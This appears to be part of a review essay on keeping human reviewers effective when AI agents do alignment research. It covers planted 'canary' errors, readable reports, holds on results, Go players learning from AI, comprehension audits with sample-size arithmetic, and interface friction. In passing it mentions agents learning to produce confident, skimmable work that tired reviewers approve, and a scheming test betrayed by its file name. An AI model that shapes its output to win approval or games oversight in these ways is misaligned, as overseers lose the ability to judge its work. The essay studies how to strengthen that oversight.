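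Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. False threat images mostly avoid this problem because the X-ray machine still works properly and the screener learns at once that the threat was false. A planted error in an agent's paper is closer to what she warned about, because it makes the agent's work look worse. The laboratory would have to tell reviewers immediately after each decision which errors it had planted, or they would misjudge the agent.

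Seeded errors are a good remedy for automation bias because they give reviewers a reason to look where the automated checker has flagged nothing. If a reviewer reads five papers a week and one in 50 contains leaked test data, the reviewer will encounter a leak about every ten weeks. If the laboratory plants a leak in every tenth paper, the reviewer will encounter one about every two weeks and find out each time whether they caught it.

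In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call such errors canaries. They suggest that a reviewer who misses one should get a break, a different task or retraining. The test still works when reviewers haven't noticed their own judgement declining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers might use the results in performance reviews, and reviewers might learn to score well without getting better at reviewing.

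That last risk is serious in research. Errors in papers vary much more than guns in suitcases do, and planted ones may have a recognisable style. Reviewers could get better at spotting edits that don't fit the surrounding text without getting better at finding the agent's own mistakes. The laboratory also needs work that it has already verified, which is scarce for hard-to-supervise tasks. It must record every seeded error and remove each one after review, because a planted false result that reached another agent's literature survey would do real damage.

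It is easier to show that false threats measure how well airport screeners perform than that they help screeners find real threats, because airports don't know how many real weapons get through. Alignment researchers could get better evidence by planting errors in the papers given to one group of reviewers but not another, then testing both groups on new kinds of error.

### Work that people can follow and failures that show

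Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe each method before they saw its results. This rule prevents an agent from changing its description to suit the score, and it gives the reviewer a fixed statement to compare with the code. It mainly helps a reviewer who has lost track of the work. Bainbridge went further and wanted the computer to make decisions using methods, and at a speed, that the person monitoring it could follow.

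How much time that rule takes depends on how closely people read. The agents produced about 160 methods for each alignment failure, in runs of up to 48 hours. At ten minutes a method, one person would need about 27 hours to read them, or a little over three working days. At an hour each, which is more realistic for someone who opens the code, it would take four working weeks. The quality of the research could also suffer, since Wen and colleagues' agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

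A laboratory could instead require people to read the work only at certain points, such as before a method moves from a small model to a large one. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work and present it all at once, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. The reviewer may lack a feel for how the project developed, but has time to study the important parts.

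Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting for it until the trend is out of control. Chen and colleagues' check on general ability could have hidden a problem too, because a pass-or-fail summary would not have shown the small drop in instruction-following after each of the ten fixes. A better report would give the size of each drop and flag that all ten scores had fallen. Laboratories can also make some faults stop the work, for instance with code that blocks training if it finds test questions in the training data.

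Readable reports can increase automation bias, however. Mitchell and colleagues note that explanations may be wrong and can make people trust a system more than they should. They also describe a feedback loop that could develop if developers use reviewers' approvals to train the next version of an agent. Tired reviewers approve work that is confident and easy to skim, so training would reward the agent for producing more of it, even if developers did not intend this. Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs and checking whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire.

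### Holding a result back

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Pausing a whole research programme is expensive, but holding back one result usually isn't. A laboratory could arrange its systems so that no finding affects the training of the next model until a named person releases it. It could also suspend releases automatically if the checker is out of service, two benchmarks for the same failure disagree sharply, or a reviewer has more papers waiting than they can read. A reviewer who is too busy to act would then delay a result instead of letting it through.

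When a result can wait and a mistake would be hard to undo later, holding the result is a better way to take over than redoing the work. A safety finding that developers are about to build into a model meets both conditions. Even a training run is easier to stop than an aircraft, because researchers save copies of the model along the way and can restart from one, though they pay for idle processors while they decide what to do.

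None of this fixes skill decay, and a reviewer who can't recognise a flaw today probably won't recognise it next week. The extra time does help someone who has lost track of the work, because they can read the code or ask a colleague. Automatic stopping also needs a trigger. In Bowkis and colleagues' example of the test file whose name reveals its purpose, every rerun gives the same reassuring result, so nothing would trigger a hold. If there are too many triggers, staff who have to clear dozens of pointless holds will look for a way to switch them off, as operators have done with alarms.

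### AI as teacher

An AI that can do a task can also comment on a person's attempt at it. Professional Go players kept practising after a machine overtook them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Professionals kept playing one another without AI help and began using Go programs to study their games afterwards.

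Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a strong program to score more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared, and players tried more moves that nobody had played before. Some of the gain may come from memorising the openings the programs play most, and because the study compares periods, other changes in the game could have contributed. But these figures show little sign that better machines made the players worse.

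Professional Go protects players' skills in ways that alignment research does not. Professionals must choose every move alone, because AI help during a game is cheating, and they earn their living by choosing well. A program can then reliably judge each move. Alignment researchers have no rule against AI help and may be rewarded for using more of it. On the tasks where their judgement matters most, no AI can yet reliably assess it. Even in Go, motivation can fade. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and gave the strength of AI as one reason.

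In research, this remedy would mean that the person goes first. A reviewer would write down their verdict on a paper and the faults they found before opening the AI reviewer's list. Mitchell and colleagues call this a pre-commitment mechanism and recommend it because people tend to agree with a recommendation they have already seen. It would also give the laboratory a running record of what its reviewers catch unaided, and would take no more effort than saving a file. Newcomers could draft an experiment themselves and then ask an agent to criticise it. The experience of the Kraków endoscopists, who learned with an AI that pointed out what they might have missed, is slight evidence that this can build skill.

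This remedy is the most likely to help skills form, and it should also reduce automation bias. But it takes time, and people are bad at following rules that slow them down. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, more than a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The remedy would also teach the wrong lesson wherever the AI is wrong, and newcomers are the least able to notice its mistakes.

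### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose that a laboratory should have to stop work that its own people can't explain. Auditors, preferably from outside the laboratory, would need the same technical knowledge as the researchers and extended access to its code, plans and experiments. They would choose particular contributions to examine. A contribution might be a completed experiment or a change to how the laboratory trains its models, even if hundreds of agents carried it out. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results would be responsible for all of it.

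The auditors study the contribution before telling anyone, then call a meeting at short notice so that the contributors don't have time to learn what they should already have known. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and how it changed. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. They must say if they learned something only after approving the work. No one has to know everything, but every important aspect needs someone who can answer questions about it.

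The required depth depends on the subject.

| Depth required | Aspects of the work |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design; how the code behaves; the research process and the reasons for changes |
| Familiarity | Main findings; analysis of the results, including anomalies |
| Limited | What happens inside the trained model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The last row addresses the objection that nobody in the industry can fully explain why these models behave as they do. The middle row is more questionable for alignment research, because the audit requires less understanding of the findings than of the code, and the hardest judgements in alignment research are often about what a result implies.

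A contribution can pass, pass on condition that the team fixes something by a deadline, or fail. One critical gap in knowledge is enough for a failure. The laboratory must then pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the auditors verify that the team understands it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no penalty, because Bodkin and colleagues want people to admit what they don't know. If the person who understood an important system leaves, colleagues who continue the work get about two months to learn it.

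Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits a laboratory needs in order to find at least one failure:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)ⁿ

where n is the number of audits. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding one. That is about 26 hours of meetings a quarter, plus a good deal of preparation by the auditors. If only 5 per cent would fail, the laboratory needs 90 audits for the same chance.

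A small number of audits gives little information about the size of the problem. If 5 per cent of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits would find at least one failure 58 per cent of the time, so finding one doesn't show whether the problem is minor or severe. If 16 per cent would fail, all 17 audits would still pass about one time in 20. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose that auditors also pick cases by warning signs, such as a large change that drew few human comments.

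They tried some of those warning signs on open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. By the end, 17 per cent of code changes showed detectable signs of AI use, a minimum estimate of actual use. The median regular contributor was submitting 183 per cent more code than in early 2024.

| Code changes by | Share with human review | Human comments per line of code, relative to early 2024 |
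|---|---|---|
| People, with no detected AI use | About 80%, unchanged | 46% |
| People, with detected AI use | Typically 8 points lower | 36% |
| Accounts that merge at least 300 changes in a quarter | Below 30%, from about 50% | Much lower than the others |

The eight-point gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect differences in who uses AI more than differences in how reviewers treat AI-written code. Comments per line fell even in code where nobody had detected AI, perhaps because much AI use leaves no trace. If each person writes nearly three times as much code and each line draws about half as many comments, total comments may not have fallen. Reviewers may be working as hard as before on much more code, as at the software company He and colleagues studied. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that open-source projects differ from frontier laboratories,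 and that these figures don't establish how well anyone understands the code.

The audits would mainly address lost situation awareness. They might also reduce automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to the machine. The audits' effect on skill is harder to predict, because people who can explain a study may still be unable to find its flaw. A team could describe every line of a test for scheming and never notice that the file name reveals it is a test. An auditor might catch this by asking what the tested model could see, but only if the auditor had kept up that skill. Bainbridge made the same point about the supervisor whom operators call for help.

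No laboratory has yet tried the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call the grading rules immature. They suggest a pilot in which failures have no binding consequences. There are few qualified auditors, and most depend on the laboratories' goodwill for access, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Competing laboratories would also be tempted to weaken the rules. Bodkin and colleagues think outside mandates on all competitors would be the strongest protection against that.

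### Friction, rotation and the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues propose changing the reviewer's daily work rather than examining the results from time to time. They divide the task between the developers of AI agents, who control what reviewers see and when, and the organisations that use agents, which control schedules, training and rewards. Their proposals fall into six groups, each relevant to some of the four problems.

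| Group | Example | Problem it seems most likely to treat |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The agent's software asks "what evidence would change your mind?" before a high-stakes approval | Automation bias |
| Decision design | People approve only the decisions that need human judgement | Lost situation awareness, through overload |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The organisation checks whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant | Automation bias |
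| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI | Skill decay, and skills that never form |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks, change tasks and share long shifts | Fatigue, which worsens automation bias |
| Role design | The organisation stops rewarding reviewers for volume | Automation bias |

Most of the groups deal with attention, and only training and exercises clearly aim to maintain a skill. The position paper draws on earlier research into automation and computer interfaces. It doesn't test its proposals on people who supervise agents, and it presents some of the proposals as new ideas. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several together, which is a sensible precaution but would make it harder to find out which ones work.

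They also answer critics who think people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks for permission. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to catch up by habit alone. The first reply is convincing, but the second is a guess about the future. If it is right, an interface built to counter today's agents may also be out of date within a year.

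Friction has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. If a question appears before every approval, reviewers could also start clicking through it without thinking, which is how approval fatigue develops. The question is more likely to work if it appears rarely, at decisions that reviewers can recognise as important.

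Alternating between assisted and unassisted work has been partly tested, with conflicting results. Unaided detection fell at the Polish endoscopy centres that alternated but not at the Japanese one. Rotating researchers between projects is riskier, because a rested reviewer who is new to a project doesn't know the current state of the work. A laboratory would do better to have people alternate between checking with and without AI on the same project.

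Role design raises a similar difficulty. Mitchell and colleagues want the reviewer to be someone who gains nothing from approving the agent's work. In research, the person who understands a project best is usually the one who directed the agents and whose name will go on the paper. A reviewer from another team would remove this conflict of interest but would need days to learn what that person already knows.
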